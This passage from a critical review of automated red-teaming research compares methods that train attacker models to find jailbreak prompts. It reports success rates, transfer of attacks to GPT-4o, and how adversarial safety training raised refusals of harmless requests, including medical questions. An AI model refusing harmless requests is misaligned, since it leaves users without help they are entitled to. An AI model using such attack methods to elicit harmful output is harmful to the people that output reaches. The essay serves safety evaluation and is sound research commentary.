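The paper's headline comparison is less solid. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the older method's prompts, while the older method's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on Active Attacks prompts. Yun and colleagues describe this as a more than 400-fold improvement, but the figures come from one target model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the 31.28% has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points over three runs. The average rates across all four target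 models are about 28% and 0.24%, which is still a large difference but closer to 120-fold.

Prompts found on a small model can help protect larger ones. Yun and colleagues used prompts found on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to train nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. After training on prompts from Active Attacks, all nine resisted more than 97% of the attacks.

Both experiments tested the models against attackers trained before the models' final safety training. The results therefore show that the models resist known kinds of attack, but not how well they would resist a new attacker trained to find their remaining weaknesses.

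### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the tests above. Lee et al. and Yun et al. both checked whether safety training damaged general ability, using six benchmarks that cover subjects such as science, common sense and mathematics. Scores changed little in both cases, with the largest drop just over one percentage point. But these benchmarks don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

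Some of the prompts printed in Active Attacks suggest this could be a problem. One is a question about the treatment of choice for tetanus, which Llama Guard put in its category for specialised advice. If the training data pairs prompts like that with refusals, the model will learn to refuse reasonable medical questions.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did measure this downside. They alternated between training an attacker and training a target model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they rewarded for resisting attacks and for answering harmless requests helpfully. The table compares the original Qwen model with versions trained against two sizes of attacker, and with AdvGame, an earlier method that also trains both models. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

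| Target model | Attacks that succeed: HarmBench | Attacks that succeed: WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed: DAN | Harmless requests refused: WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Trained against the 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Trained against the 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 6.4 |
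| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 18.8 |

The larger attacker produced a safer model, but refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless requests rose from fewer than one in a hundred to about one in nine, even though the training had also included harmless requests from the same dataset. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method preserves compliance with harmless requests, which seems overstated for this version. The small change on XSTest could be due to chance, since results on that test varied by about two percentage points between runs.

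The method was weakest against DAN, a collection of existing jailbreaks, where about a quarter of attacks still succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker's narrow range of prompts left the target model unprepared for other styles. AdvGame did better on DAN but refused nearly a fifth of XSTest's harmless requests.

None of the three experiments trained or tested a model on prompts found under a similarity requirement. Lee and colleagues and Yun and colleagues required only that prompts be in natural language, and Bullwinkel and colleagues scored how faithful each prompt was to a harmful goal. It is therefore still unknown whether training on prompts close to ordinary questions would remove the weaknesses near those questions.

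Such training might also cause more unnecessary refusals. If a developer teaches a model to refuse "What would you say to a colleague who is always late?", the model may start refusing the reference prompt too. A polite and helpful answer would be a better training target for a harmless question. The developer could then compare refusal rates on the reference prompts before and after training, and run a new search at several similarity floors.

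### Publishing methods and withholding prompts

The researchers justify publishing mainly with the usual argument that developers can find and fix failures before they cause harm. Lee and colleagues make this argument, as do Bullwinkel and colleagues, who add that their attackers directly help to produce safer models. Yun and colleagues released their code, as did Lee and colleagues.

Both ethics statements also acknowledge the risk. Lee and colleagues warn that people could use their method to attack commercial models at scale, because the prompts also work on models that weren't used in the search. In their tests, about 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained on Llama-2-7b-chat drew harmful responses from GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model.

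Lee and colleagues suggest defending the target model by filtering its responses with the classifier used to train the attacker. This should work well against the prompts from that search, because the attacker learned to elicit responses that the classifier flags. It would do little against an attacker trained with a different classifier, or against harmful responses that the classifier misses.

Bullwinkel and colleagues published their method but released no new dataset, and they redacted parts of the successful examples to avoid spreading harmful content. Their reasoning seems sound, because anyone can paste a working prompt into a chatbot, while using the method takes computing power and some skill. But withholding prompts protects less when the code is public, and it makes the results harder to check. Outsiders who can't see an altered prompt can't judge whether it kept its meaning or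 test it again. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the full prompts to the model's developer and to independent reviewers, and by publishing the success rates and the results of each check.
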